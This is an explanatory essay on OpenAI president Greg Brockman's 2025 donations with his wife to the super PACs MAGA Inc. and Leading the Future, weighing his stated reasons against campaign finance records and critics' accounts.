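# Greg Brockman's explanation of his donations to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future

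## The donors, the two super PACs and the sums

Greg Brockman is the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In September 2025 he and his wife, Anna Brockman, gave $25 million to each of two super PACs, MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. MAGA Inc. is the main super PAC supporting President Donald Trump. AI investors and executives use Leading the Future to back candidates who favour AI development. The couple pledged another $25 million to Leading the Future for 2026 but did not pay it.

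Brockman explained the gifts in a February 2026 interview with WIRED, which other outlets then reported on. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports that he tied the money to OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, and said he cared about AI policy rather than party. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that OpenAI employees criticised the money for Leading the Future as an attempt by the company's leadership to block AI regulation. Most of the payments are a matter of public record.

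Brockman joined the payments company Stripe in 2010 as its fourth employee and became its first chief technology officer in 2013. He founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever and did much of the recruiting of its first researchers. These details come from *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026), a hostile profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. He and Anna Brockman had stayed out of the public eye until they took up national politics, according to a profile of the couple in The Information, a technology news site. In the autumn of 2025 they attended a White House state dinner and two other dinners there. Neither had ever made a federal donation of comparable size, according to *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, an analysis of campaign finance records by the Washington news outlet NOTUS.

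### Contribution limits and disclosure

US law treats gifts to candidates and gifts to super PACs very differently. For the 2025–26 elections, an individual may give a candidate's campaign at most $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which political committees report their donors and spending. Primary and general elections count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 over an ordinary cycle. Spouses have separate limits even if only one has an income, so the law firm Perkins Coie puts a couple's maximum at $14,000 per candidate.

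No such ceiling applies to super PACs, which may accept any amount from people, companies and labour unions. A super PAC may make only "independent expenditures", such as advertising that it plans without the campaign it helps, and it may not give money to candidates or parties, according to a chart that the law firm Caplin & Drysdale published with its *FEC Updates Contribution Limits for 2017-2018*. MAGA Inc.'s independence from Trump is open to doubt. Crosby and Sims (2026) point out in *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* that Trump has described its funds as "my money that I control", a form of control that the law prohibits.

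Super PACs must also name their donors. Their public reports list anyone who gives more than $200, along with the donor's employer and occupation, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. Because committees file these reports at intervals, a large gift can remain undisclosed for months. The public learned of the Brockmans' September donations from filings made in January 2026. Nonprofit advocacy groups do not have to name their donors. Build American AI, the nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future, can run advertisements that mention candidates without disclosing who paid for them, so long as it avoids phrases like "vote for", NOTUS reported.

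### MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future

According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, MAGA Inc. raised $305 million between the 2024 election and early February 2026 (*Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million*, 2026). Groups supporting Joe Biden set the previous record for a president in the year after an election, $57 million, when he was expected to run again, whereas Trump cannot run again. Donors of $1 million or more supplied 96% of MAGA Inc.'s money. A spokesperson said the committee would help candidates who support Trump's agenda, Schouten reported for CNN in *Trump's super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*.

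MAGA Inc. is technically a hybrid committee. According to *Who funds MAGA INC.?* by PaidForPolitics, a site that compiles FEC data, it has one account that can give to campaigns and takes only limited contributions, and another that takes unlimited contributions for independent advertising. An individual may give no more than $5,000 a year to the first account, so nearly all of the Brockmans' money must have gone into the second.

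Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network backed by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Fortune (2025) reported that it would support both Democrats and Republicans and use campaign donations and digital advertising to head off burdensome AI regulation. According to the Brennan Center, the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, pledged $50 million of the total, and the Brockmans pledged the other $50 million. Smaller backers include the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI search company Perplexity. In December 2025, Leading the Future gave $5 million each to its two affiliated super PACs, Think Big and American Mission.

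### What the couple paid and what they pledged

The clearest evidence on the Leading the Future gift is the committee's year-end report to the FEC, *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed on 30 January 2026. It lists $12.5 million from Greg Brockman, "president and co-founder" of OpenAI, and $12.5 million from Anna Brockman, both received on 12 September 2025. For Anna Brockman's employer and occupation, it notes only that the committee had asked for the information. Andreessen Horowitz had given $25 million on 22 August, and Perplexity $100,000 on the same day. The couple gave almost exactly half of the $50.1 million that donors contributed in the reporting period, which covered the committee's first months.

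The evidence for MAGA Inc. comes from news reports on its filings. According to Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*, MAGA Inc. also reported receiving the money on 12 September, so the couple's donations reached both committees on the same day. The first reports attributed the full $25 million to Greg Brockman. NBC News later found in FEC records that he and his wife had each given MAGA Inc. $12.5 million, according to The Independent. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* also cites FEC records and reports four equal payments, one from each spouse to each committee.

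The table sets these payments beside the pledge and beside the two earlier donations by Greg Brockman that appear in published accounts.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Paid | Pledged but not paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Greg Brockman | Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign | $2,700 or $5,400 (accounts differ) | – |
| 2018 | Greg Brockman | Rep. Patrick McHenry's re-election campaign | $2,700 | – |
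| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $12.5 million | – |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $12.5 million | – |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | – |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | – |
| Expected in the first quarter of 2026 | The couple | Leading the Future | – | $25 million |
| **Total since 2025** | | | **$50 million** | **$25 million** |

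Several records show that the Brockmans did not give the last $25 million of their $50 million pledge to Leading the Future. The super PAC raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which the AI politics publication Transformer built from FEC data, lists the Brockmans at $12.5 million each on 31 March and Andreessen and Horowitz at $25 million each. The two investors had thus paid their $50 million pledge in full, while the Brockmans had paid half of theirs. Stan reported that the couple gave nothing in the second quarter either, and in June Brockman told OpenAI staff in a message that he and his wife had given $25 million so far and had no plans to give more.

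### The gift's weight within MAGA Inc.

MAGA Inc. raised about $102 million between 1 July and 22 December 2025. The Brockmans' $25 million was the largest contribution of the period and made up 24.5% of the total. The next largest were $20 million from Foris DAX, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, and $11 million from the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov. Together, these three donors gave $56 million, or 55% of the total. Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) correctly put their share at more than half, while Singh's *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* put it at nearly half.

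The gift is a smaller share of MAGA Inc.'s fundraising over a longer period. The committee had already raised $176.9 million between January and June 2025, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2025), and NOTUS put the total for the whole year at more than $289 million. The couple gave just under 9% of that total. By mid-October 2026 MAGA Inc. had raised $449.4 million since the start of 2025, and the couple's share had fallen below 6%. The committee would have been the richest of its kind even without their gift. It began 2026 with $304.4 million in cash, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), while the super PAC aligned with the House Republican leadership raised about $71 million in all of 2025.

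The Brockmans were MAGA Inc.'s largest donors in the second half of 2025. The Revolving Door Project wrongly calls them the largest of the whole year. In the Brennan Center's list, which runs from the 2024 election to the start of 2026, Foris DAX comes first with $30 million. The Brockmans, with $25 million, tie for second with the combined donations of the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren. The investor Jeffrey Yass follows with $16 million. This order depends on counting the Brockmans as one donor, because Greg Brockman's own $12.5 million is less than Yass gave.

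The Brockmans' combined $50 million places them high among the country's political donors, but not at the top. Musk gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and committees in 2025, more than anyone else whose giving is public, and Yass gave nearly $54.5 million, by NOTUS's count. On the Democratic side, an investment company owned by George Soros gave one super PAC $52 million in January 2025. Unlike Yass and Soros, who both have long records as major donors, the Brockmans had given little before.

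### Earlier donations and the size of the jump

Published accounts give different figures for Greg Brockman's largest earlier gift. Attack of the Fanboy, summarizing the WIRED article, reports $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. NOTUS, citing FEC records, reports $2,700 to the same campaign in September 2016. The contribution limits at the time probably explain the difference. For the 2015–16 cycle, the FEC (2015) set the individual limit at $2,700 per candidate per election. The law blog Inside Political Law (2015) explained that the primary and general elections counted separately, so one person could give a candidate $5,400 in total. Both accounts would be right if Brockman gave the maximum for each election in two separate contributions.

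The couple's $25 million to MAGA Inc. is about 4,630 times Greg Brockman's largest earlier donation if the higher figure for that donation is used, and about 9,260 times if the lower figure is used. The same multiples apply to Brockman alone, because he gave $12.5 million to each of the two committees in 2025.

Part of this jump comes from the change of recipient. It helps to break the first ratio into its factors:

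$25,000,000 ÷ $5,400 ≈ 2 × 1.30 × 1,786 ≈ 4,630

The factor of 2 reflects that two people gave in 2025 and one in 2016. The factor of 1.30 is the increase in the limit on what one person may give a candidate over a cycle, from $5,400 to $7,000. The remaining factor of 1,786 is $25 million divided by $14,000, the most the couple could lawfully have given any one candidate in 2025–26, and only a recipient without a contribution limit could have accepted the rest of the money.

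Brockman's earlier donations were also at the legal maximum, if the $5,400 figure for the Clinton campaign is correct. The $2,700 he gave in 2018 to McHenry, a North Carolina Republican, matched the limit for one election, which the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2017-2018* (2017) had left unchanged. Donations at the limit are a poor measure of how much a person would have liked to give. His went to both parties, though two donations are too few to establish a habit.

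Still, the caps only partly explain the jump, because Brockman could legally have given more in 2016. Super PACs could already take unlimited sums from individuals, and the national party committees could take $33,400 a year, as Caplin & Drysdale's *2015-2016 Federal Contribution Limits* shows. If NOTUS is right that none of his federal contributions before September 2025 exceeded $2,700, he made no large gift through either route. He may also have had much less money to give in those years. The jump reflects a decision to start giving on a large scale as well as a move to recipients that could accept such sums.

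Other donors to MAGA Inc. also gave far more than they had before. Sokolov went from a few four-figure contributions to $11 million. Crypto.com had given nothing to federal candidates or committees in earlier cycles. The venture capitalist Asha Jadeja, who gave $33,400 to Clinton's joint fundraising committee in 2016, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in the autumn of 2025. The Independent reported that NBC News had counted a dozen donors whose gifts of at least $1 million to MAGA Inc. in late 2024 and 2025 were larger than any they had previously made to other federal recipients. The Brockmans are therefore part of a wider group of new megadonors, and an explanation based on AI alone would not account for the others.

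### Other OpenAI executives and the company itself

Few of Brockman's colleagues gave anything in 2025, and most of those who did gave a few thousand dollars to campaigns of both parties. According to Gizmodo, the largest contributions by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were $7,000 to a fund for the Democratic senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, gave $3,500, the limit for one election, to the Republican congressman Darin LaHood. Greg Brockman's $25 million share of the September gifts was roughly 3,600 times Altman's largest contribution of the year.

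Most of these gifts also went to recipients with contribution limits, and Altman has given more where no limit applied. After the 2024 election he donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Brockman's $25 million is 25 times that amount, which is probably the fairer comparison because neither donation was capped.

OpenAI says that it has given nothing to super PACs and has no employee-funded political committee. By the Revolving Door Project's count, the company spent $5.01 million from 2023 to 2025 on lobbying over AI, copyright, privacy and related matters. The couple gave about ten times that amount to two committees in one day. Their political giving also exceeds their only large charitable donation to attract wide notice, the $5.5 million they gave in the summer of 2026 to help buy land near the nest of two well-known bald eagles in California (Lake, 2026, *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman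 gave $5.5 million to protect the home*).

### Conflicting totals

Published figures for the couple's political giving run well above the $50 million that they paid. The most confusing are in Lake's article on the eagles, which cites the Brennan Center for the claim that Greg and Anna Brockman "each" gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. The Brennan Center had written that the two gave that sum together, and FEC records confirm this, showing $12.5 million from each. Lake also wrote that the couple had put $50 million into Leading the Future "earlier this year", but they had paid $25 million, in 2025. Those two claims add up to $100 million, yet the same article cites The Information for a total of roughly $75 million.

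The $75 million figure has a different flaw, which is that it counts the whole Leading the Future pledge as money given. The Information reached it by adding $25 million for MAGA Inc. to $50 million for Leading the Future. This was an easy assumption to make at the time, because Leading the Future was still telling reporters in February 2026 that the second payment would arrive in the first quarter. In July 2026, after two quarters had passed without that payment, the Revolving Door Project repeated the $50 million as a sum already donated. The couple pledged $75 million across the two committees and paid $50 million of that.

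The wider network around Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the super PAC itself reported $50.3 million to the FEC and its two affiliates added less than $1 million from outside donors, according to NOTUS. That leaves about $74 million with no named source. The network claimed $70 million in cash at the end of the year, and its three super PACs held only about $50 million of that, so about $20 million of the unexplained money must have been cash held elsewhere, presumably by the nonprofit Build American AI. The rest could be money that the nonprofit had already spent, or pledges that the network counted as funds raised, including the Brockmans' own. Build American AI does not have to name its donors, so a gift from the couple would not appear in any FEC filing. No published account reports such a gift.

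## What Brockman said about his reasons

Greg Brockman explained the couple's donations several times between December 2025 and the autumn of 2026. He spoke for both of them, although half the money came from Anna Brockman. In the published quotations, he says a lot about AI, less about Leading the Future and very little about MAGA Inc.

All of these explanations came after the couple had donated. The closest thing to a statement from the time is a remark Brockman made at a White House meeting of AI executives in September 2025, the month of both gifts. According to the Revolving Door Project, he thanked Trump for the way "this administration has really embraced AI". The remark is weak evidence of why he gave, because guests at such events tend to compliment their host.

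### The post on X in December 2025

In late December 2025, Brockman announced on X that he and his wife had started making political contributions. He gave the general reason that the United States "must work closely with builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" to develop AI responsibly and stay "globally competitive" (Business Insider, 2026). His support for Leading the Future had been public since August, but the gift to MAGA Inc., which made up half of the money, was not disclosed until shortly after the post.

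Brockman also used the phrase "American innovation", apparently in this post rather than in the WIRED interview. On 26 January 2026, more than two weeks before the interview came out, an account credited to The Verge attributed the phrase to the post. According to the same account, he praised the administration for engaging with the AI community, which is the closest he came in the post to giving a reason for supporting Trump in particular.

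Responsible development and competitiveness don't commit him to any particular policy. Someone who wants mandatory safety testing could endorse both aims, and so could someone who wants no new rules. His choice of partners for the government is more informative, since builders, researchers and entrepreneurs all make or study technology. OpenAI's statement *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), issued five months later, also includes workers, civil society, independent experts and the public among those who should shape AI's future. Brockman did not say that the government should ignore these groups, but he wanted to promote its cooperation with his own industry and the researchers around it.

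### The WIRED interview of February 2026

WIRED published its interview with Brockman on 12 February 2026. The quotations here come from two reports on it, Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* and an article by Attack of the Fanboy. (ICE is the federal immigration enforcement agency.) Gizmodo's piece is openly hostile to Brockman, but the two reports agree on what he said.

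Brockman may have spoken to WIRED well before the interview was published. Gizmodo inferred that the interview took place before federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis in January, the first on 7 January. If so, he gave it within about two weeks of his post on X, or even before the post, and the differences between the two statements probably do not reflect a change of mind.

His broadest reason was the importance of AI. He predicted that it would be "the most impactful thing humanity has ever created" and said that "making that benefit everyone" was what mattered most. He called the mission of developing it "bigger than companies, bigger than corporate structures", and he saw support for AI-friendly policy the same way. On this view, he could donate as a private citizen and still serve OpenAI's stated purpose.

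Wanting AI to benefit everyone could justify many uses of $50 million, including safety research, access to AI in poor countries, or a campaign for regulation. Brockman's more specific reason was that "a small number of politicians" were "really putting themselves out there" by calling AI important for the country, although they knew the position was unpopular. Gizmodo reports that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. As AI loses support, politicians have less to gain from defending it, and donors' backing matters more to those who do. The sentence that Business Insider quotes from the December post contains nothing about public opinion, so the published record of this reason begins with the interview.

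Brockman also denied a partisan motive, though Gizmodo and Attack of the Fanboy only paraphrase the denial. Gizmodo reports that he saw himself as an apolitical technology founder. Attack of the Fanboy's headline says that AI is "bigger than politics", but this is the outlet's summary. In the closest quotation, Brockman was comparing the mission with companies, not with politics.

Brockman acknowledged that some of his colleagues disagreed with him and said that OpenAI had never had complete consensus. According to Attack of the Fanboy, some employees accepted that the company had to deal with policymakers but thought the donations were larger than its business interests required. Neither outlet quotes him explaining why he gave so much or why he split the money equally between the two super PACs.

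WIRED asked Brockman for comment again after agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good on 7 January and Alex Pretti on 24 January, during an immigration operation that Trump had ordered. Brockman did not comment directly on the killings, but replied that AI was "a uniting technology" and could be "so much bigger than what divides us today". Gizmodo dismissed this as public relations. By contrast, executives at other AI companies had publicly criticised the federal actions, and Sam Altman had reportedly expressed concern about some enforcement policies to OpenAI's staff.

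It is hard to infer Brockman's motive from the reply, because a donor who cared only about AI might well decline to discuss immigration enforcement, and so might one who wanted to stay on good terms with the president. If AI could unite people who disagree about everything else, that would be a reason to keep it out of party disputes. The reply doesn't address how a gift to one party's president makes that harder.

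### Polling on AI

Brockman's claim that public opinion was turning against AI is the easiest part of his case to check against outside evidence. Attack of the Fanboy reports that he cited research in which Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. Gizmodo compared his claim with a September 2025 Pew Research Center poll, in which only 10% of Americans said they were more excited than concerned about AI and 57% rated its risks to society as high. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% expected it to make them better.

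These figures support his description of AI as unpopular. They do not show that it was becoming less popular, because a single poll measures opinion at one time. The 10% figure also does not mean that the other 90% were mainly worried, since some people may be equally concerned and excited. A question about creativity does not measure whether voters will punish a candidate for supporting AI, which is what a politician needs to know.

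Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, wrote in October that the public had "dramatically" soured on both AI and data centres, but gave no figures. The two subjects had become a dividing line for candidates of both parties, and some Republicans had broken with Trump to call for stricter guardrails on AI. By the 2026 midterm elections, politicians who favoured AI were under the kind of pressure Brockman had described in February.

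The case for spending money against this pressure depends on whether people's worries about AI are justified. A donor who supports AI's defenders may help the country avoid a mistake if the public has misjudged the technology, but weakens a useful check on the industry if the public is right that the risks are high. The Pew figures don't show whether the public is right, and Brockman's remarks as reported do not address the possibility that it is.

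### The remarks of May 2026

Brockman returned to the subject at least twice in May 2026, both times to talk about Leading the Future. In an interview, he said he did not agree with all the group's spending decisions, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Stan. On 28 May he rejected claims that OpenAI was funding the super PAC and said the money had come from him and his wife personally, Gizmodo reported. That same day the super PAC's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, had criticised part of an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of the most advanced AI models.

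Neither remark adds a reason for giving, but the comment on spending decisions qualifies his earlier ones because it separates the cause he wanted to support from the organisation he funded. He could believe that politicians who favour AI deserve help and still think the super PAC had chosen some of the wrong people to help or attack. Stan's article does not identify the decisions he had in mind, so it is unclear whether he objected to the group's tactics or to the policies it was promoting.

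Brockman's comment about whose money it was fits his earlier view that the mission is bigger than any company. But in February he had explained the gifts by citing the mission of OpenAI, which he helps run, and by May he was asking people to keep the company out of it. The two positions are consistent only if OpenAI's purpose is distinct from its interests, which outsiders have little means of checking.

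### Donors with one topic

Brockman has also called himself and his wife "donors interested in only one topic", namely AI, according to InternetUA's *Дружина співзасновника OpenAI стала одним із найбільших спонсорів Республіканської партії* (2026), a Ukrainian article of 3 November that summarises a Vanity Fair profile of Anna Brockman. The quotation is translated back into English, and InternetUA in turn credits the news site charter97.org, so his original words may have been different, perhaps the common phrase "single-issue donors". The article gives no date or occasion for the remark. He may have made it to Vanity Fair, or the magazine may have taken it from an earlier statement.

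Whatever its date, the remark is a clearer statement of the position he took in February. A single-issue donor supports whoever is better on that issue, so he can give a large sum to a Republican president's super PAC without being loyal to Republicans as such. The description therefore makes Brockman's denial of a partisan motive easier to believe. But the denial is little guide to the money's effects, because MAGA Inc. can spend a single-issue donor's gift the same way as anyone else's.

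Anna Brockman also donated, and the InternetUA article is one of the few sources on her reasons. Before her marriage, she worked at the file-storage company Dropbox and the venture capital firm Basis Set Ventures. Her interest in AI comes largely from her own experience of seeking medical care. People in the technology industry told Vanity Fair that she takes an independent part in decisions, both in the family and at OpenAI. Her hope for AI in medicine would fit her husband's talk of benefits for everyone, but the summary does not connect it to her choice of super PACs.

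### The argument in premises

Brockman never set out his case step by step. Put together from his statements, with the gaps filled as favourably to him as possible, it runs as follows:

1. AI will be the most consequential technology people have ever made, so it matters enormously that it goes well and benefits everyone.
2. Government policy has a large influence on whether that happens.
3. Policy will be better if officials support the development of AI and work closely with the people who build it.
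4. Supporting AI is unpopular, and increasingly so, and too few politicians will do it without help.
5. Large political donations can provide that help, at a cost that the Brockmans can easily bear.
6. For this purpose it does not matter which party a politician belongs to.

**Conclusion:** The Brockmans have good reason to give large sums in support of politicians who favour AI, whatever their party.

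The table shows where each premise comes from.

| Premise | Source in Brockman's statements |
|---|---|
| 1. Importance of AI | WIRED interview |
| 2. Influence of policy | Implied in the X post and the interview |
| 3. Cooperation with builders | X post; the interview adds support for AI-friendly politicians |
| 4. Unpopularity of AI | WIRED interview |
| 5. Usefulness of donations | Implied in the interview; he is not on record about the cost |
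| 6. Irrelevance of party | WIRED interview; the undated "one topic" remark |

Much of the argument's force comes from how small the gift is relative to the stakes. InternetUA puts the couple's fortune at almost $30 billion. A gift of $25 million is less than a tenth of 1% of that, comparable to about $170 for a household worth $200,000. If AI policy matters as much as Brockman believes, even a small chance of improving it would justify the expense. But by the same reasoning, a donor who helps bring about bad AI policy does harm on the same scale.

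Brockman's argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, that policy improves when officials support AI's development and work closely with its builders. Many people accept that AI is enormously important and conclude that governments should restrain the companies that make it. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) named two of them, the prize-winning AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among those whose case for regulation Leading the Future would try to counter. They and Brockman agree on AI's importance but differ on whether the builders' advice makes policy better or merely more convenient for the builders. Brockman doesn't argue this point in his published remarks.

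The evidence for the fifth premise, that donations can help, is mixed. Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Fairshake helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto sceptic, in 2024, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost her primary for a Senate seat in California. Leading the Future had a similar success in 2026, when Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who favours stricter AI rules, lost a congressional primary after the group campaigned against him.

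By the autumn of 2026, according to Yildirim, any association with Leading the Future had become "almost poisonous" to candidates. About a hundred Democratic campaign staffers had signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse its money. Brockman wanted to protect politicians who took an unpopular position, but a donation that makes the position look bought may leave them more exposed, even if it also frightens their opponents. This became clear only after the couple gave, so it is stronger evidence against the premise that donations would protect these politicians than against the couple's judgement in September 2025.

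### What the gift to Leading the Future requires

If the six premises hold, they come close to justifying the gift to Leading the Future. The group chooses candidates from either party based on their position on AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that at its launch the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", let China take the lead in AI or make it harder to spread the technology's benefits. Brockman expressed similar aims when he mentioned competitiveness in his post on X and universal benefit in his interview. A donor who accepted his premises could think the group worth funding without preferring either party or holding any view about taxes, immigration or foreign wars.

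Brockman's reasoning also depends on Leading the Future being able to tell good AI policy from policy that is merely good for AI companies. In his post, he called for AI to be "developed responsibly" as well as competitively. A super PAC that attacked every candidate who wanted safety rules would serve only half of that aim. In May, he admitted that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, which suggests that even he thought the assumption did not hold completely. This disagreement does not undermine the choice of a cross-party AI group in principle, because he could have looked for a better one or set one up.

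### What the gift to MAGA Inc. requires

The gift to MAGA Inc. needs a premise of a different kind. The committee's purpose is to strengthen Trump and the candidates who support his agenda, and AI is one part of that agenda. To get from Brockman's argument to this gift, a donor would also have to believe the following:

7. Strengthening Trump politically will improve AI policy by enough to outweigh whatever else the money helps to bring about.

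There is a reasonable case for the first half of this premise. A president can do things for AI that no single member of Congress can. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Trump has eased regulatory barriers, streamlined permits for large data centres and signed executive actions to challenge state AI laws. He had more than three years left in office when the Brockmans donated. He also fits Brockman's description of a politician who speaks up for AI even though it is unpopular. Brockman's thanks at the White House and his praise for the administration on X show that he thought well of its AI policy. For someone who shares that opinion, one president's support could be worth more than that of many legislators.

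It is less clear how the money would make that policy more likely. Brockman argued in the interview that politicians who defend AI risk losing voters' support and need help to withstand that. Trump does not face that risk because he cannot run again. MAGA Inc. can help other candidates, but it chooses them for their support of Trump, and by October 2026 some Republican candidates disagreed with him over AI guardrails. Leading the Future chooses candidates in a way that is much closer to what a single-issue donor would want. Giving half of the money to MAGA Inc. makes sense only if Trump's own political strength or goodwill was worth the less precise choice of candidates, and Brockman has not said that it was.

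Trump is also unpopular. On the day the interview appeared, an Associated Press poll put his approval at 36%, Gizmodo reported. If AI's main political problem is public distrust, a closer association with Trump could make that problem worse.

The premise also depends on how the administration performs on the "responsible" half of Brockman's stated aim. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which AI companies may give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had dropped an earlier draft, which allowed up to 90 days, after his adviser David Sacks relayed the industry's objections. Both versions were voluntary, and the signed order rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. This can be called responsible policy if companies will test their own models properly, but someone who doubts that they will would have to judge the administration good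 for competitiveness and weak on safety. The order came nine months after the gift, so it cannot have influenced Brockman's decision, though it can help show whether his judgement was sound.

Brockman's explanation is thinnest on the second half of the premise, which concerns everything else the money helps to bring about. A donor to MAGA Inc. has no practical way to limit a gift to the AI part of Trump's agenda. When WIRED asked about Minneapolis, Brockman could have said that he deplored the killings but still thought the administration's AI policy worth supporting, or that he approved of its other policies too. Either answer would have helped to complete the argument. He answered that AI could be bigger than what divides people, which is a hope about the technology and doesn't address what else a stronger president would do.

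## What outside critics say the money is for

Brockman has said so little about MAGA Inc. that others have supplied their own accounts of the gifts, any of which could be true without the others. Watchdog groups think Brockman and his wife were buying political favour. Opponents of Trump argue that money for a president's super PAC supports all of his policies, whatever the donor cares about. Advocates of AI regulation argue that Leading the Future works against the mission Brockman cites.

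### Buying favour for OpenAI and its industry

The Revolving Door Project accuses Brockman of working with Andreessen and Horowitz to "purchase influence over tech policy". According to its profile, the AI industry wants Washington to speed up data centre construction, override or block state AI laws, and provide loan guarantees for new infrastructure. The profile says Brockman himself has pushed for the guarantees.

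Even a small concession of this kind could repay the gifts. OpenAI is one of the companies leading Stargate, a $500 billion programme to build data centres. If the builders borrowed the whole sum, a guarantee that lowered their interest rate by a hundredth of a percentage point would save them $50 million a year, as much as the couple gave to the two super PACs combined.

The Brennan Center sees Brockman's gift to MAGA Inc. as part of a pattern. Many of the committee's large donors work in industries that stand to gain from Trump's policies, such as cryptocurrency and oil and gas. Several donors also benefited personally. Benjamin Landa gave $5 million and became ambassador to Hungary. Trump pardoned Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes, weeks after Walczak's mother gave $1 million, and the pardon application mentioned her political donations. In Brockman's case, the Brennan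 Center notes only that the AI industry has favoured Trump's stance on AI, and it alleges no personal benefit.

More broadly, it argues that MAGA Inc. raised a record sum for a president who cannot run again and published no plan for spending it. Donors who mainly wanted to win elections would presumably have asked where the money was going. A wish to please Trump would explain why donors gave anyway.

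MAGA Inc. had already received money linked to another OpenAI leader, Sam Altman. His eye-scanning start-up, Tools for Humanity, gave the committee $5 million days before the January 2025 inauguration, according to Tech Policy Press.

The charge could be true even if no one made a secret bargain, since officials may still take a large donor's calls or hesitate to disappoint him. It could also be true if Brockman is sincere, because someone who believes that OpenAI's success is good for humanity has an especially strong reason to seek influence on its behalf.

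Brockman answers that the mission is bigger than any company and that he was helping politicians who had already spoken up for AI. The dates allow a stronger reply, which he has not made. Trump unveiled Stargate the day after his inauguration, nearly eight months before the couple gave, so they may have been rewarding a policy they liked, as donors to every party do, with no need to buy it.

This is a good answer to the claim that the gift created Trump's support for AI, but a weaker one to the claim that it helped keep that support or shape its details, because a president who expects something in return can change his mind. But as OpenAI's president, Brockman would gain from pro-AI policy whatever his motives, so the gain alone cannot show why he gave.

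### Supporting everything the president does

Gizmodo rejected the idea that Brockman could fund Trump and remain an apolitical defender of AI. It called the administration fascist and counted the killings in Minneapolis among the things Trump's donors were sustaining. It argued that Brockman was doing nothing unusual for a technology executive, but that the public should remember who had paid for Trump's rule once Trump was gone.

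Invective aside, critics argue that the Brockmans cannot reasonably claim to have supported only Trump's AI policy, because they knew their money would also strengthen him on immigration, the courts and everything else. If they gave because of AI, the argument goes, they must have either chosen to tolerate the rest of his programme or declined to consider it. Neither position is neutral, especially for people rich enough to have supported AI in many other ways.

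Tech Policy Press also criticizes MAGA Inc. itself, saying it places "an alarming and highly unusual amount of political financial power" under a sitting president. A fund that large can give Trump leverage over candidates who want its help, on any subject he chooses, even if some of its donors liked only his AI policy.

The couple made the gift four months before the killings, but Gizmodo also criticizes Brockman for not commenting directly on the killings afterward.

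Brockman has said that he and his wife care about one topic. The best defence of that position, which he has not spelled out, is that any support for a politician also helps the policies the supporter doesn't care about or dislikes. People who vote for a candidate because of one policy do not necessarily endorse the others, and a donor who waited for a politician without serious faults would never give to anyone. A defender could add that MAGA Inc. would have started 2026 with about $279 million even without the couple's money, so their gift can have made little difference to immigration enforcement.

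If $25 million was too little to affect the rest of Trump's agenda, it was probably also too little to affect his AI policy, unless it earned the donors particular attention on AI. So if Brockman's defenders play down the gift's wider effects, they either make it look pointless or lend some support to the charge that it bought favour.

### The QuitGPT boycott

The objection to funding Trump reached a large audience through QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to stop using ChatGPT. A loose coalition of activists and digital organisers started it after records revealed the couple's donations, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. Unnamed organisers called the MAGA Inc. gift "the spark" in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information in the public interest. The campaign's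 public supporters include the actor Mark Ruffalo and the former congressman Jamaal Bowman.

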